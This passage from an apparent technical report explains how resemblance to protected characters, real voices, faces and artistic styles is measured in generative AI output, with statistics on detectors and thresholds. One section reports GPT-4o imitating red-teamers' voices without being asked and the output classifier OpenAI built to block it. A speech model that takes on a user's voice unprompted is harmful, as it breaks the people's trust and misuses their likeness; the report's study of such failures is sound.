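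Prompts with a name produced recognizable content about 50% of the time, averaged over the models, and indirect prompts did so 27–28% of the time. The models refused 7–8% of indirect prompts and, judging by the overall averages, about 21% of prompts with a name. Runway's model and the two Amazon models refused about 80% of prompts with a name, and most of the ones they accepted asked for logos. This suggests that some safeguards depend heavily on a list of names, though the companies don't disclose how the safeguards work.

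The results also varied by category. The next table gives the averages for 60-word descriptions without a name.

| Category | Refusal rate | Occurrence rate |
|---|---|---|
| Superheroes and villains | 15% | 48% |
| Commercial logos | 2% | 31% |
| Video game characters | 8% | 28% |
| Other comic and cartoon characters | 9% | 27% |
| Celebrities | 6% | 8% |

Superheroes appeared most often, even though the models also refused requests for them most often. The models almost never refused requests for logos, except for DALL·E 3, which refused them more than any other category. The low rate for celebrities may be partly due to vague descriptions. The short description of Daniel Craig, a lean actor with dark hair, blue eyes and a strong jaw, fits plenty of other actors. Developers may also have removed celebrities from the training data or altered faces in the output.

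The occurrence rate was 1.7 times as high for famous targets as for less famous ones, while the refusal rate was only 1.2 times as high. Targets from Western and Eastern countries had similar results. Hoag and colleagues warn that the gap between famous and less famous targets may be overstated, because Qwen3-VL probably recognizes famous ones more easily. Llama 3.1 8B chose the less famous targets, so none of them can be very obscure.

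Many of the indirect prompts make their target obvious, as do the keywords that Sarna and colleagues used. The keywords for Wonder Woman include a golden lasso, a tiara and Amazonian armour. A description of Apple's logo mentions a bitten fruit and a technology company based in California. The 27–28% rate is therefore closer to measuring capability than propensity. A test of propensity would start with real requests from people who wanted an ordinary plumber or warrior, and count how often a protected character appeared.

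Hoag and colleagues also caution that their benchmark doesn't assess legal risk, whether companies are meeting their legal obligations, or how they trained their models. It covers only some kinds of protected material. The refusal rate is uncertain because most services report only that they blocked a request for its content, without giving a more specific reason. Nano Banana's error messages didn't include even that, so the researchers counted its "unknown" errors as refusals.

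### What the detector's errors do to the results

The detector's 67.7% accuracy and 71.3% F1 score on its 14,809 labelled images (6,885 with the target and 7,924 without) also give its false-alarm rate, assuming that the F1 score refers to the images with the target. Let *t* be the number of true matches and *f* the number of false matches. Accuracy counts the true matches and the correctly rejected images:

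$$t+(7{,}924-f)=0.677\times 14{,}809\approx 10{,}026$$

The F1 score gives a second equation:

$$\frac{2t}{t+f+6{,}885}=0.713$$

The solution is *t* ≈ 5,942 and *f* ≈ 3,840. This confirms the recall of 86% (5,942/6,885) and gives a false-alarm rate of 48% (3,840/7,924).

A detector with a 48% false-alarm rate and 86% recall would flag at least 48% of any set of pictures, even if none showed anything protected. In the benchmark it flagged only about 30% of the pictures from indirect prompts (27.5% of prompts, divided by the 92.5% that weren't refused), so the error rates from the test can't apply there. The false-alarm rate on those pictures was at most about 30%, and at most about 9% for descriptions of celebrities.

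The measured false-alarm rate was probably too high, because the test's labels covered only the intended target and its images came from collections built around famous names.

The true rate in the benchmark depends heavily on its unknown false-alarm rate. If recall was 86%, the flagged share of 30% could mean any of the following:

| Assumed false-alarm rate | True share of pictures with recognizable content |
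|---|---|
| 0% | 35% |
| 10% | 26% |
| 25% | 8% |

Comparisons between models are safer than absolute rates, as long as the detector makes about the same errors on each model. People still need to check the absolute rates, a step Hoag and colleagues left to future work. Labelling 400 randomly chosen pictures would be enough to estimate the true share to within about five percentage points.

### Automatic judges and people

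Sarna and colleagues used human judges for their 50 characters because vision-language models (models that answer questions about images) tend to raise false alarms, while pixel distances miss even obvious cases. But people can't easily judge every picture in a larger benchmark, such as the one by Hoag and colleagues, where 14 models produced about 45,000 pictures.

*Can Large Vision-Language Models Detect Images Copyright Infringement from GenAI?* (2025) tested seven models on 1,000 pictures. Some showed Iron Man, Batman, Spider-Man, Superman or Mario, and others were look-alikes made with instructions to avoid the character. People labelled the pictures, with ten of them voting on the hardest 50. The models found nearly all the real characters but wrongly flagged many look-alikes. Without example pictures to guide it, Claude 3.5 had a precision within two percentage points of the share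 of pictures that really showed the character, for all five characters, which is about what it would have got by answering yes almost every time.

Labelled example pictures usually helped, but precision stayed low. When the researchers asked GPT-4o mini to justify its false alarms, its answers listed a single feature, such as golden armour, or several, such as a hat, moustache, overalls and gloves. The researchers asked for a plausible reason after the fact, so these answers may not show how the model reached its decisions. Look-alikes are the hardest case, so precision could be higher on a mix of ordinary pictures.

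Liu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CopyJudge*, tried to make the judgement more reliable by following a test that US courts use. Their system compares an output with one particular protected image in four steps:

1. GPT-4o describes both pictures by elements such as composition, colours and theme.
2. It removes elements that copyright doesn't protect, such as generic ideas and common patterns.
3. Three copies of GPT-4o score the similarity of what is left, read each other's scores and reasons, and revise their own for up to five rounds.
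4. Another copy gives the final score.

The judges also see pairs of pictures that people have already scored. The table compares the system's accuracy with that of two embedding methods, SSCD and PDF-Emb. PDF-Emb is a network trained on pairs from the same collection as the table's general pairs.

| Method | 4,000 general pairs | Cartoon characters | Artworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSCD | 43.7% | 58.3% | 90.0% |
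| PDF-Emb | 79.9% | 61.7% | 81.7% |
| CopyJudge | 75.7% | 91.7% | 93.3% |

The large gain on cartoon characters makes sense, because SSCD detects copied pictures and a character can appear in a completely new one. On artworks, the gain over SSCD is two pictures out of 60. The researchers picked the cartoon and artwork examples by hand as clear cases, so borderline pictures would probably lower the scores.

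CopyJudge's 75.7% accuracy on the general pairs is only slightly better than the roughly 73% a program would get if it always answered that a pair doesn't infringe. That baseline comes from the scores of the weakest methods, which suggest that only about 27% of the pairs counted as infringing. On a sample of 200 pairs, GPT-4o alone had an accuracy of 73.7%, and the full system had 78.5%.

CopyJudge also needs the protected image as a reference, so it can confirm a suspected likeness but can't discover one that nobody thought to check. A general detector such as Qwen3-VL needs no reference image but recognizes only what it has learned. A developer could use such a detector to flag suspicious pictures for people to review. At the error rate in Hoag and colleagues' test, it would miss about one real match in seven, so people would also have to review some of the pictures it didn't flag.

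## How can a developer tell whether a synthetic voice or face resembles a real person?

A developer has to check whether the product speaks in the synthetic voice the developer approved, and whether that voice sounds like somebody else. For the first check, a tester compares each output with recordings of the approved voice, a task speech researchers call verification. For the second, the tester has to search a reference set of many people's voices. The same software can score both, but a search produces far more false matches.

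### What a speaker embedding captures

A speaker embedding has the same length however long the recording is. To make an x-vector, a standard type from 2018, researchers train a network to recognize which of a fixed set of speakers is talking, then use numbers from inside the network as the embedding. ECAPA-TDNN, a 2020 successor, works similarly but gives more weight to the informative moments of a recording. Some newer systems first pass the recording through WavLM, a network that learned general features of speech from unlabelled audio.

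Speaker-embedding networks learn whatever separates speakers, and a few features are enough for that. In *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis*, Carbonneau, van Niekerk and colleagues (2025) tried to predict measurable features of about 1,200 people's speech from seven types of embedding. Average pitch and timbre (the quality that distinguishes two voices saying the same words at the same pitch) were fairly predictable, but speaking rate, the length of sounds, and variation in pitch and loudness were not. The older x-vectors held more of this information than newer embeddings that are better at telling speakers apart.

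Carbonneau and colleagues warn that the networks can ignore accent, though they didn't measure it directly. The networks are also unlikely to capture someone's favourite phrases, since the same person says different words in different recordings.

An embedding can miss a likeness that people hear, such as a similar speech rhythm. *Speech Rhythm-Based Speaker Embeddings Extraction from Phonemes and Phoneme Duration* (2024) notes that rhythm affects how similar listeners find two speakers. Carbonneau and colleagues propose measuring rhythm separately, by comparing how long two speakers hold each type of sound and how long they pause. By this measure, the average distance was 2.15 between two halves of one person's recordings and 18.40 between people with nearly the same speaking rate. Pauses account for about two-thirds of the 18.40, and everyone was reading prepared sentences, so the measure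 may work differently on conversation.

### Scoring a match

Developers usually score how alike two voices or faces are by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. They usually summarize a system's accuracy by its equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common. Suppose five pairs of recordings by the same person score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, and five pairs by different people score 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. With a threshold of 0.45, the test misses one of the five same-person pairs and wrongly matches one of the five different-person pairs, so the equal error rate is 20%.

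A low error rate is good when the system's task is to tell people apart. Researchers who build voice imitators want a high error rate when the system tries to distinguish the imitation from the real person. At 0% the system always distinguishes them, and at 50% it is only guessing.

Carbonneau and colleagues used the equal error rate to look for distortions. When they split one person's recordings into two random groups, the rate was about 50%, as it should be. When they put the short recordings in one group and the long ones in the other, it fell to between 30% and 39%, so the embeddings were partly separating recordings by length. Moderate background noise lowered it to between 15% and 38%. A filter that changed the balance of high and low frequencies lowered it to 1% for one embedding, and correcting the balance brought it back to 50%.

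All of these distortions make recordings of one person seem to come from two people. A developer who compares a clean synthetic voice with an actor's film dialogue could therefore miss a real likeness. Carbonneau and colleagues recommend using recordings of similar length, preferably of the same sentences, measuring the noise in both, and matching their frequency balance.

### GPT-4o and the approved voice

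OpenAI faced this verification problem with GPT-4o, which uses a single network to take in and produce speech. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), more than 100 outside red-teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, tested versions of the model from March to June 2024. In rare cases, the model imitated the user's voice without being asked. In one recording that OpenAI published, the model bursts out with "No!" and then continues its sentence in a voice like the tester's.

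OpenAI linked some of these cases to very short, often inaudible messages from the user, which can happen when someone coughs or uses the model hands-free in a noisy car. Spoken conversations also have more turns than written ones, and more of those turns are cut off or malformed. OpenAI didn't explain why such turns would lead to imitation. The model may continue the conversation as if it were still the user's turn.

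OpenAI added three defences:

- It gave the model a sample of the approved voice and trained it on ideal answers in that voice.
- It allowed only preset voices, which it had created with voice actors.
- It built a separate classifier that checks the output while the model is speaking and blocks it if the speaker doesn't match the chosen preset.

The classifier had a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 1.0 in English. In a sample of other languages, drawn from roughly the world's 20 most widely spoken, precision was 0.95 and recall 1.0. The test set included other preset voices, clips in which the model had copied a voice from the prompt, and recordings of people. OpenAI says the system caught 100% of "meaningful deviations" from the preset voice, but doesn't say how large a deviation had to be to count as meaningful.

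The classifier's precision would probably be much lower in everyday use, because real imitations are rare. OpenAI didn't publish the share of test conversations that contained a wrong voice, but if it was half, a precision of 0.96 would mean that the classifier wrongly flagged about 4% of the conversations with the correct voice. At that rate, it would wrongly interrupt about 400 out of 10,000 conversations if only one contained a real imitation. OpenAI acknowledges that the system cut off conversations in languages other than English more often than necessary.

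This classifier can't detect a resemblance in the approved voice itself. A conversation in the Sky voice would have passed, whoever Sky sounded like.

These figures describe a 2024 system, and OpenAI has since released newer speech models, including gpt-realtime in August 2025. Newer models from other developers can also drift from their intended voice. *Reproducing the Speech Labels of Qwen3-Omni's Talker* (2026) describes extra training that gave Qwen3-Omni, an open model from Alibaba, particular voices. The trained model kept those voices when users typed their questions, but when users asked aloud, the similarity to the model's usual version of the voice fell from 0.995 to 0.81 for one voice and 0.74 for another. The original model didn't drift in this way, so the extra training caused the problem. Adding spoken questions to the training data fixed the drift in one set-up but caused new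 drift in another.

A synthetic voice can also drift during a long conversation. In *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026), the similarity between a speech model's output and the voice it had copied from a short sample fell from 0.757 to 0.685 as the session went on. *A Novel Automatic Framework for Speaker Drift Detection in Synthesized Speech* (2026) looks for such gradual changes by comparing segments of the same recording. A developer should therefore check the voice with spoken questions and in long sessions, and repeat the checks after any extra training.

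### Searching through many people

A verification system has one chance of a false match per output, while a search has one for every person in the reference set. If the comparisons are independent and each has a false match rate of p, the chance of at least one false match in a search of N people is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

At a false-match rate of 0.1%, a search through 1,000 unrelated people has about a 63% chance of returning at least one false match ($1-0.999^{1000}$), and a search through 10,000 returns ten false matches on average. The last column of the table shows how low the rate must be to keep the chance of any false match at 5%.

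| People searched | Average false matches at 0.1% | Chance of at least one | Rate needed for a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 1 in 1,950 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% | 1 in 19,500 |
| 10,000 | 10 | over 99.9% | 1 in 195,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | almost 100% | 1 in 19.5 million |

A developer launching five voices makes five times as many comparisons as one launching a single voice. If each comparison has a 0.1% chance of a false match, checking five voices against 1,000 people gives at least one false match 99% of the time.

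Any threshold that works for verification is therefore too low for a large search, and the developer has to raise it as the reference set grows. A higher threshold misses more real likenesses and is harder to test. To show that the false match rate is below 1 in 19,500, a tester needs about 58,500 unrelated pairs without a single match. If the rate were 1 in 19,500, that many pairs would produce three matches on average, and would produce none only 5% of the time. Making that many pairs takes recordings of at least 340 people. The comparisons also aren't fully independent, since an ordinary voice probably resembles many people and an unusual one very few.

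Verification thresholds are also designed to test whether two recordings come from the same person, not whether they sound alike. Two different people can sound alike, and a synthetic voice is never literally a recording of the person it resembles. A "false match" in verification may therefore be the likeness the developer is looking for, and only listeners can determine whether it is.

Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning*, tried to stop a voice-imitating program from copying protected speakers. Their simplest filter compared the user's sample with every recording of those speakers and substituted a different voice if any score was above 0.86, the default threshold for their embedding. Even with one protected speaker, the filter replaced so many permitted voices that the average similarity between their samples and the program's output fell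 from 0.87 to 0.63, the same as for the protected speaker. A filter given each speaker's true identity left the average for permitted voices at 0.87. The automatic filter probably failed because it compared each sample with many recordings of the protected speaker, and each comparison was another chance of a false match.

They also compared the program's outputs with the other protected speakers. An output's similarity to the closest of these speakers averaged 0.91 when there were 14 of them and 0.94 when there were 99, while the average similarity to all of them was about 0.7. The scores are high partly because they compared outputs with each speaker's average embedding, which usually gives higher scores than a single recording does. They used no human listeners, so we don't know whether anyone would have heard these likenesses.

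*Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (Lee, Shin and Lee, 2026) describes a system that lets people opt out of voice imitation. It stores an embedding for each person who opts out and shifts the model's internal activations away from that person's voice as it generates speech. Similarity fell from 0.66 to 0.48 for people in the training data and from 0.67 to 0.49 for people outside it. An older method that made the voices nearly random reached 0.11, so a score of 0.48 probably means much of the likeness remains.

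The two studies also show why a developer can't reuse a threshold from a different scale. A score of 0.66 counts as a successful imitation on the scale Lee and her colleagues used, while 0.63 counts as a different person's voice on Lertpetchpun and colleagues' scale.

### The people in the training data

An obvious check is to compare a synthetic voice with the voices of the speakers the model was trained on, since the developer has their recordings. In *Hearing the Whispers*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an outsider could tell whose voices a developer had trained a model on. They gave three text-to-speech models extra training on a few dozen speakers each. Then they gave each model several recordings of a person, with transcripts, asked it to repeat them, and measured how close the results were to the originals.

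The test's AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen training speaker scores higher than a randomly chosen outsider, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC ranged from 0.84 to nearly 1.0, depending on the model and the recordings. With one model, it rose from about 0.87 when the tester had one recording of the person to nearly 1.0 with seven to nine. With that many recordings, the test detected about 95% of the training speakers while wrongly flagging 1% of the outsiders.

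The models imitated speakers from their training data only slightly more closely than other speakers, however, with an average difference in similarity of 0.041 for men and 0.034 for women. These models can imitate almost anyone from a short sample, so leaving someone out of the training data does little to prevent a likeness if a user supplies a recording. Because the tester provides the person's voice, the result measures the models' ability to imitate someone rather than how often they do so unprompted. It also may not apply to models trained on many thousands of speakers.

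Cai and colleagues also tried to detect whether the developer had used a particular recording. They reached an AUC of 0.81 with speaker embeddings and 0.90 with features that preserve moment-to-moment rhythm and melody. This fits with Carbonneau and colleagues' finding that speaker embeddings discard much of that information.

Training with differential privacy, which limits how much any one recording can affect the weights, cut the AUC to about 0.53. It usually lowers speech quality too.

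Voice conversion turns a recording of one person into the voice of another, but the output can still reveal the original speaker. In *Quantifying Source Speaker Leakage in One-to-One Voice Conversion*, Wellington, Liu and Yamagishi (2025) compared a histogram of the output's similarity to the original speaker with a histogram of its similarity to the target. They used the Earth Mover's Distance, the least movement needed to turn one histogram into the other. A small distance means the output is about as close to the original speaker as to the target. Their leakage score is the distance expected from how alike the two speakers already were, divided by the measured distance, so a higher score means more leakage.

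With recordings chosen to be realistic for consumer speech devices, the leakage score was 6.5 when the original speaker was a woman and the target a man, and 1.1 when the speakers had matching characteristics. With cleaner recordings, the scores were 1.2 and 0.6. These numbers are only a rough guide, because each comes from a single pair of speakers and the researchers measured leakage with the same embedding that the conversion system used. Still, a company that makes a product voice by converting an actor's speech should check the result against that actor as well as the target.

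### Faces that match almost everyone

Face recognition also compares embeddings, and studies of generated faces show how a threshold behaves in a very large search. Researchers generate artificial faces to train recognition systems without using photographs of real people. But the generators learn from real photographs, so their faces may resemble the people in them.

*Unveiling Synthetic Faces* (Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2024) compared every image in six synthetic collections with every image in the generator's training data. Almost every synthetic face had a match in the training data at a threshold that gives 0.01% false matches on a standard benchmark. But some of the generators were trained on FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 photographs, and at a rate of 0.01%, each synthetic face would match an average of seven of those by chance.

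Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel therefore inspected the 1,500 closest pairs in each collection by eye and counted a likeness only if several observers all agreed. They excluded children, whom both people and software find hard to tell apart, and images without a face. Every collection still contained some faces that clearly came from training photographs, even DCFace, whose creators had already removed images that scored too close to the training data.

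In *Not All Similarity Is Leakage*, Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of search with nine synthetic collections and several recognition networks, at a false-match rate of 0.1%. At least 99.9% of the faces in every synthetic collection matched someone in each of the two largest sets of real photographs, even when the generator had never used those photographs. The researchers call matches with unused photographs phantom leakage.

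The recognition networks also disagreed. One network matched 0.3% of the faces in one synthetic collection to a set of celebrity photographs, and another matched 97.4%. Some networks found far fewer matches than a false-match rate of 0.1% predicts. At that rate, each synthetic face would have about 70 chance matches in FFHQ, but one network found a match for only about 1% of the faces in some collections. Its false-match rate there must have been far below the 0.1% that the researchers had measured on a different set of photographs.

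Borsukiewicz and colleagues' solution is to ask how close real people are to each other. For each synthetic face, they find the most similar real face. For each real face, they find the most similar face of a different real person. They average the scores of five networks and calculate

$$\text{SO}=100\times P(s_{\text{synthetic}}>s_{\text{real}})$$

Here $s_{\text{synthetic}}$ is the best score of a randomly chosen synthetic face and $s_{\text{real}}$ is the best score of a randomly chosen real one. The result is called Scaled Overlap. A value of 50 means that synthetic faces are about as close to real people as real people are to one another, and a higher value suggests copying.

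They also averaged each synthetic person's images into one embedding and compared these embeddings. Only IDNet (57.1), SFace2 (68.5) and CemiFace (93.3) then scored above 50. The SynMulti-PIE collection scored 15.2 against photographs its generator had never used, although all its faces had "matched" someone in those photographs at the fixed threshold.

Five of the 55 images of each supposedly synthetic person in CemiFace were copied photographs of a real person. With these removed, CemiFace still scored 89 because its creators had used embeddings of real people to specify which identities to generate.

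A developer could apply the same idea to voices by measuring how close each of 1,000 real speakers is to the most similar other speaker, then checking whether the synthetic voice is unusually close to its own nearest match. The developer wouldn't have to borrow a threshold, but the test measures only how unusual the closeness is. Real people can sound alike too, so a synthetic voice with an ordinary score could still resemble someone in a way the public would notice.

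### Asking listeners

A tester can play listeners two clips and ask whether the same person is speaking. Huang, Wu and Toda (2024) used this test in *Multi-speaker Text-to-speech Training with Speaker Anonymized Data* to evaluate five methods for disguising voices. They recruited 500 people online and collected 2,750 ratings per system on a four-point scale, where higher scores meant the speakers sounded more alike. Two real recordings of the same person averaged 3.66, so listeners weren't certain even then. Disguised voices averaged between 1.28 and 2.39 when compared with the originals.

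Huang and colleagues point out that no one has established what score is low enough. Two of the five methods would pass with a limit of 1.5, and all five would pass with a limit of 2.5. They think legal specialists and perhaps the public should help choose the limit. The listeners' ratings correlated strongly with the equal error rate of an automatic system (−0.95), but the comparison covers only five methods.

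Comparing clips works only if the tester already has someone in mind. A tester can also play the new voice to a panel of listeners and ask, "Does this remind you of anyone?" This can reveal a resemblance to anyone whose voice the listeners know. Listeners should not know which company made the voice or whom it might resemble, since a suggested name can make them hear a likeness. If 3% of people would name a particular actress, a panel of 100 has a 95% chance of including at least one who does.

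The tester needs control voices of the same age, sex and accent, because listeners may name a famous person even when the voice doesn't resemble theirs. If 6 out of 200 listeners name a particular actress for the new voice and 5 out of 200 name her for an unrelated one, there is no sign that the new voice is especially like hers.

A naming test will miss anyone the panel doesn't know, such as a local radio presenter. Carbonneau and colleagues note that people who don't know a speaker have trouble judging habits such as rhythm and pronunciation, so friends may hear a likeness that strangers miss. Disputes can depend on the difference between similarity scores and what people who know the speaker hear, as with Sky and *Greene v. Google*, a lawsuit over a synthetic podcast voice.

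A software search can suggest people the panel wouldn't name. Instead of applying a threshold, the tester can take the 20 people who score highest and have listeners compare each person's voice with the new one. As with software, more comparisons produce more false matches. If a panel wrongly hears a likeness in 5% of unrelated pairs, 20 such comparisons will produce one false match on average.

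## Can resemblance of style be measured?

A tester can compare a suspicious voice with one person's recordings, or a picture with one photograph, but a style has no single original to compare against. In pictures, style includes colour, brushwork and composition; in prose, word choice, sentence length and how close the narrator stays to a character; and in music, genre, instrumentation and a singer's manner. Many artists share each of these traits, and an artist may show a trait strongly in one work and faintly in the next, so likeness of style is a matter of degree. Some tests leave style out, including the image benchmark by Hoag and colleagues, which covers characters, celebrities and logos.

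Researchers usually use authorship as a proxy for style, counting two works as alike if the same person made them. This makes a score easy to check, because museums and publishers record who made each work. But some artists change style and others share one, so the method mislabels some pairs.

### Training a network to ignore the subject

Many image networks learn from pairs of altered copies of the same image. The training program might take a photograph of a dog, turn one copy grey and blur another, then adjust the weights until both copies get similar embeddings. The network learns to recognize the dog and ignore colour and texture, which make up much of what people call style.

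Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*, altered their copies of each training image only by flipping, rotating and resizing them, which preserves colour and texture. They also collected 511,921 web images whose captions contained at least one of 3,840 style tags, such as the name of an artist, a movement or a medium. They trained the network to give similar embeddings to images that shared a tag. Images tagged with one painter's name may show a bridge, a garden and a cathedral, so the network has to find something they share other than their subject. The trained network is called CSD (contrastive style descriptors).

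"Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models" tested CSD on 80,096 pictures by 1,119 artists from WikiArt, an online art encyclopedia. For each test picture, CSD picked the most similar picture in the rest of the collection. The two pictures were by the same artist 64.6% of the time, compared with 0.09% by chance. The figure was 59.4% for an ordinary CLIP embedding and 36.0% for SSCD, the copy detector.

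CSD often confused artists with similar styles. It mistook Claude Monet for Alfred Sisley and Gustave Loiseau, who painted similar landscapes, and Pablo Picasso for Georges Braque, a fellow Cubist. Even when it got the artist wrong, it usually got the movement right. In a small test with four choices per question, 30 people without art training did worse than most of the networks, so a poor score isn't just a fault of the software.

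CSD did much worse on pictures that Stable Diffusion 2.1 generated. In this test, a match counted as correct if its caption contained an artist or other style tag from the prompt.

| Pictures | Most similar picture had the right label |
|---|---|
| Real paintings on WikiArt | 64.6% |
| Generated from "A painting in the style of" an artist | 24.5% |
| Generated, showing a woman in an artist's style | 10.8% |
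| Generated, showing a house in an artist's style | 6.4% |
| Generated, showing a dog in an artist's style | 4.9% |
| Generated from prompts that users wrote | 5.7% |

These low figures don't show how much of the failure is due to CSD. Stable Diffusion may have imitated the artist badly, or CSD may have missed a good imitation.

### When an artist's own works fail the test

Somepalli and colleagues also scored generated pictures against the average embedding of an artist's real works. After reviewing pictures for 96 artists, they suggested that a score below 0.5 means the artist's style is absent and a score above 0.8 means it is strongly present. Stable Diffusion 2.1's low score for the fantasy illustrator Greg Rutkowski supports these thresholds, because the model's developers had reportedly excluded his work from the training data, which the researchers learned afterwards.

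Frochte (2026), in *When Style Similarity Scores Fail*, tested whether a high score is evidence for one particular artist. His test uses only real works:

$$g_k=w_k-c_k$$

For artist *k*, $w_k$ is the median similarity among the artist's own works, and $c_k$ is the median similarity between those works and the works of the closest other artist. The gap $g_k = w_k - c_k$ is negative when the artist's works are typically more similar to another artist's works than to each other. For the Japanese painter Kawanabe Kyōsai, $w_k$ is 0.449 and the similarity to works by the printmaker Tōshūsai Sharaku is 0.534, so the gap is −0.085.

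The gap was negative for 20 of 89 artists. Only three of the 20 were clearly below zero after allowing for the small number of works per artist, so the total is more reliable than the list of names. The total also depends on the set-up, because adding artists to the comparison can lower a gap but cannot raise it. With 89 artists and ten works per artist, 19% to 28% of artists had a negative gap in three different collections.

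Frochte then asked four recent image generators, including FLUX 3 and Nano Banana 2, for pictures in the style of eight named artists. The intended artist ranked first out of 89 for 88 of 95 pictures when the artist had a large positive gap, but for only 1 of 92 when the gap was negative. The real works of the four artists with negative gaps did almost as badly, at 2 of 24, so the low rank doesn't measure how well the generators imitated them. Of the 24 pictures meant to look like Isaac Levitan's, 19 were closest to the works of Ivan Shishkin, another Russian landscape painter.

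A positive gap can also mislead. All of Francisco Goya's works in the collection were etchings, and few other artists there were mainly printmakers. When Frochte removed Goya's name from the prompts and asked only for an etching of the same subject, all 18 pictures still matched Goya best. For Frans Hals, whose technique most painters in the collection shared, 16 of 18 pictures matched him with his name in the prompt and 10 of 18 without it. A developer checking for unrequested styles could therefore wrongly detect Goya's style in any etching.

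One possible correction lowers the similarity scores of works in crowded parts of the embedding space, where some works are close to almost everything. It improved results on real works, but among the 92 generated pictures in the negative group, it only increased the number for which the intended artist ranked first from 1 to 3. Choosing better reference works helps with the problem of technique. Frochte recommends including several artists for each technique, using works in a single technique for each artist, and reporting separately on artists who still fail. For those artists, he would use human comparison.

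Comparing two versions of a model is safer than relying on a single score. If a developer uses the same artist, prompts and reference works for both, whatever makes that artist's scores high or low affects both versions. But the newer version's output may still have become more like the artist's tradition or technique in general, and not more like the artist's own work.

### Detecting the effect of an artist's name

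Developers can also measure how naming an artist in a prompt affects the image. Su, Shechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images*, generated 1.95 million images covering 110 artists and tested whether software could identify the artist named in the prompt. No method exceeded 91% accuracy in any test. They also tested whether software could tell if the prompt named any artist at all. A classifier using CSD was right 92.5% of the time for short prompts and 70.2% of the time for longer prompts like those that users write, compared with 50% for guessing.

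Longer prompts probably weaken the influence of an artist's name. With the generator SDXL, the average CLIP similarity between pictures made with and without the name was 0.571 for short prompts and 0.738 for long ones, so the name changed the picture less in a long prompt. Somepalli and colleagues concluded that complex prompts increase style copying, but also observed that visible copying from users' prompts usually occurred with short prompts. Su and colleagues' measurements support that observation.

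In two newer models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, including an artist's name in the prompt often had little or no effect. Su and colleagues suggest that the developers may have filtered the training data. They add that these models might still produce the style if a user described it, so testing with names alone could make a model look safer than it is.

In a sample of 10,000 prompts from users of the image generator Midjourney, 74.5% named no artist. Any resemblance to an artist's style in pictures made from those prompts would probably be unintended. This benchmark was not designed to find such resemblance, because its labels come from names in prompts.

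### Who wrote this passage?

Researchers have measured style in prose for longer, because they have often needed to identify the author of a disputed text. Authorship attribution means picking the most likely author from a list of candidates, and authorship verification means judging whether one person wrote two texts.

A simple method counts common words such as "the" and "upon", which writers use at fairly steady rates whatever the topic. Since "the" is far more common than "upon", the tester rescales each rate by subtracting the average for all candidates and dividing by the standard deviation. A measure called Delta then averages the differences between the text and each candidate:

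$$\Delta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|z_i(\text{text})-z_i(\text{author})\right|$$

Here $z_i$ is the rescaled rate of word *i*, and *n* is the number of different words compared. Suppose a text scores 2 for "upon" and −1 for "the". An author who scores 1.6 and −0.6 is at a distance of (0.4 + 0.4)/2 = 0.4, and one who scores −0.6 and 0.6 is at a distance of (2.6 + 1.6)/2 = 2.1, so the first author is the better match. Real tests compare many more words.

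Newer methods train an embedding to place passages by the same author close together, but the similarity scores for same-author and different-author pairs still overlap a lot. *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports an average similarity of 0.73 for 500-word passages by the same author and 0.58 for passages by different authors. A quarter of the same-author pairs scored below 0.66, and a quarter of the different-author pairs scored above 0.69. If the scores follow a bell curve, a threshold halfway between the averages would misclassify about 30% of the pairs. Using 2,500-word passages didn't separate the authors any better.

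Topic can also be mistaken for style. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) asked six language models to imitate over 400 ordinary writers. Each model received a summary of a text and five samples of the writer's other work, and had to write the text. The table shows how often an attribution program ranked the imitated writer among its top five guesses for text by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, with and without the samples.

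| Writing | Candidates | Real text | Imitation with samples | Summary only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 50 | 94.9% | 92.2% | 87.7% |
| Emails | 150 | 79.8% | 59.6% | 28.9% |
| Blogs | 100 | 95.5% | 44.3% | 19.6% |
| Forum posts | 100 | 89.7% | 35.6% | 19.1% |

The 92.2% for news is weak evidence of imitation, because articles written without any samples reached 87.7%. Journalists tend to cover particular subjects, so the summary alone was often enough to identify the writer. The samples helped much more with emails and blogs, though the imitations still fell well short of the real texts. Increasing the number of samples from two to ten made little difference.

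In *Generation, Evaluation, and Explanation of Novelists' Styles with Single-Token Prompts* (2025), Rezaei, Rajaei Moghadam and colleagues trained models to write like Dickens, Austen and other 19th-century novelists, then scored the results with a classifier trained on the novelists' real sentences. They consider this a reliable alternative to human judges. But such classifiers assign every sentence to one of the authors in their training data, so a sentence labelled "Dickens" might be closer in style to a contemporary who wasn't included.

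### What readers notice

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) used human judges in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They had 28 writers from leading US creative writing programmes and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) write passages of up to 450 words in the manner of 50 celebrated authors. Writers and models worked from the same 20 sample excerpts, description of the author's style and outline of the content. The writers then compared pairs of passages, one human and one AI, alongside the author's own version, and never judged their own work.

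With prompting alone, these expert readers strongly preferred the human imitations for style, with an odds ratio of 0.16, where 1 would mean no preference. The researchers then further trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. The expert readers now chose the AI passage for style about 74% of the time, which gives an odds ratio of 8.16 (odds of 74 to 26 divided by odds of 26 to 74). The 516 general readers chose it about 80% of the time.

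The median cost per author was $81, including generating 100,000 words. The passages shared little wording with the originals, so a test for copied text would not have flagged them. But the result shows what a model can do when someone deliberately trains it on one author's books and names the author in the prompt, not how often an ordinary model unintentionally imitates a living author's style.

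### Copied plots and characters

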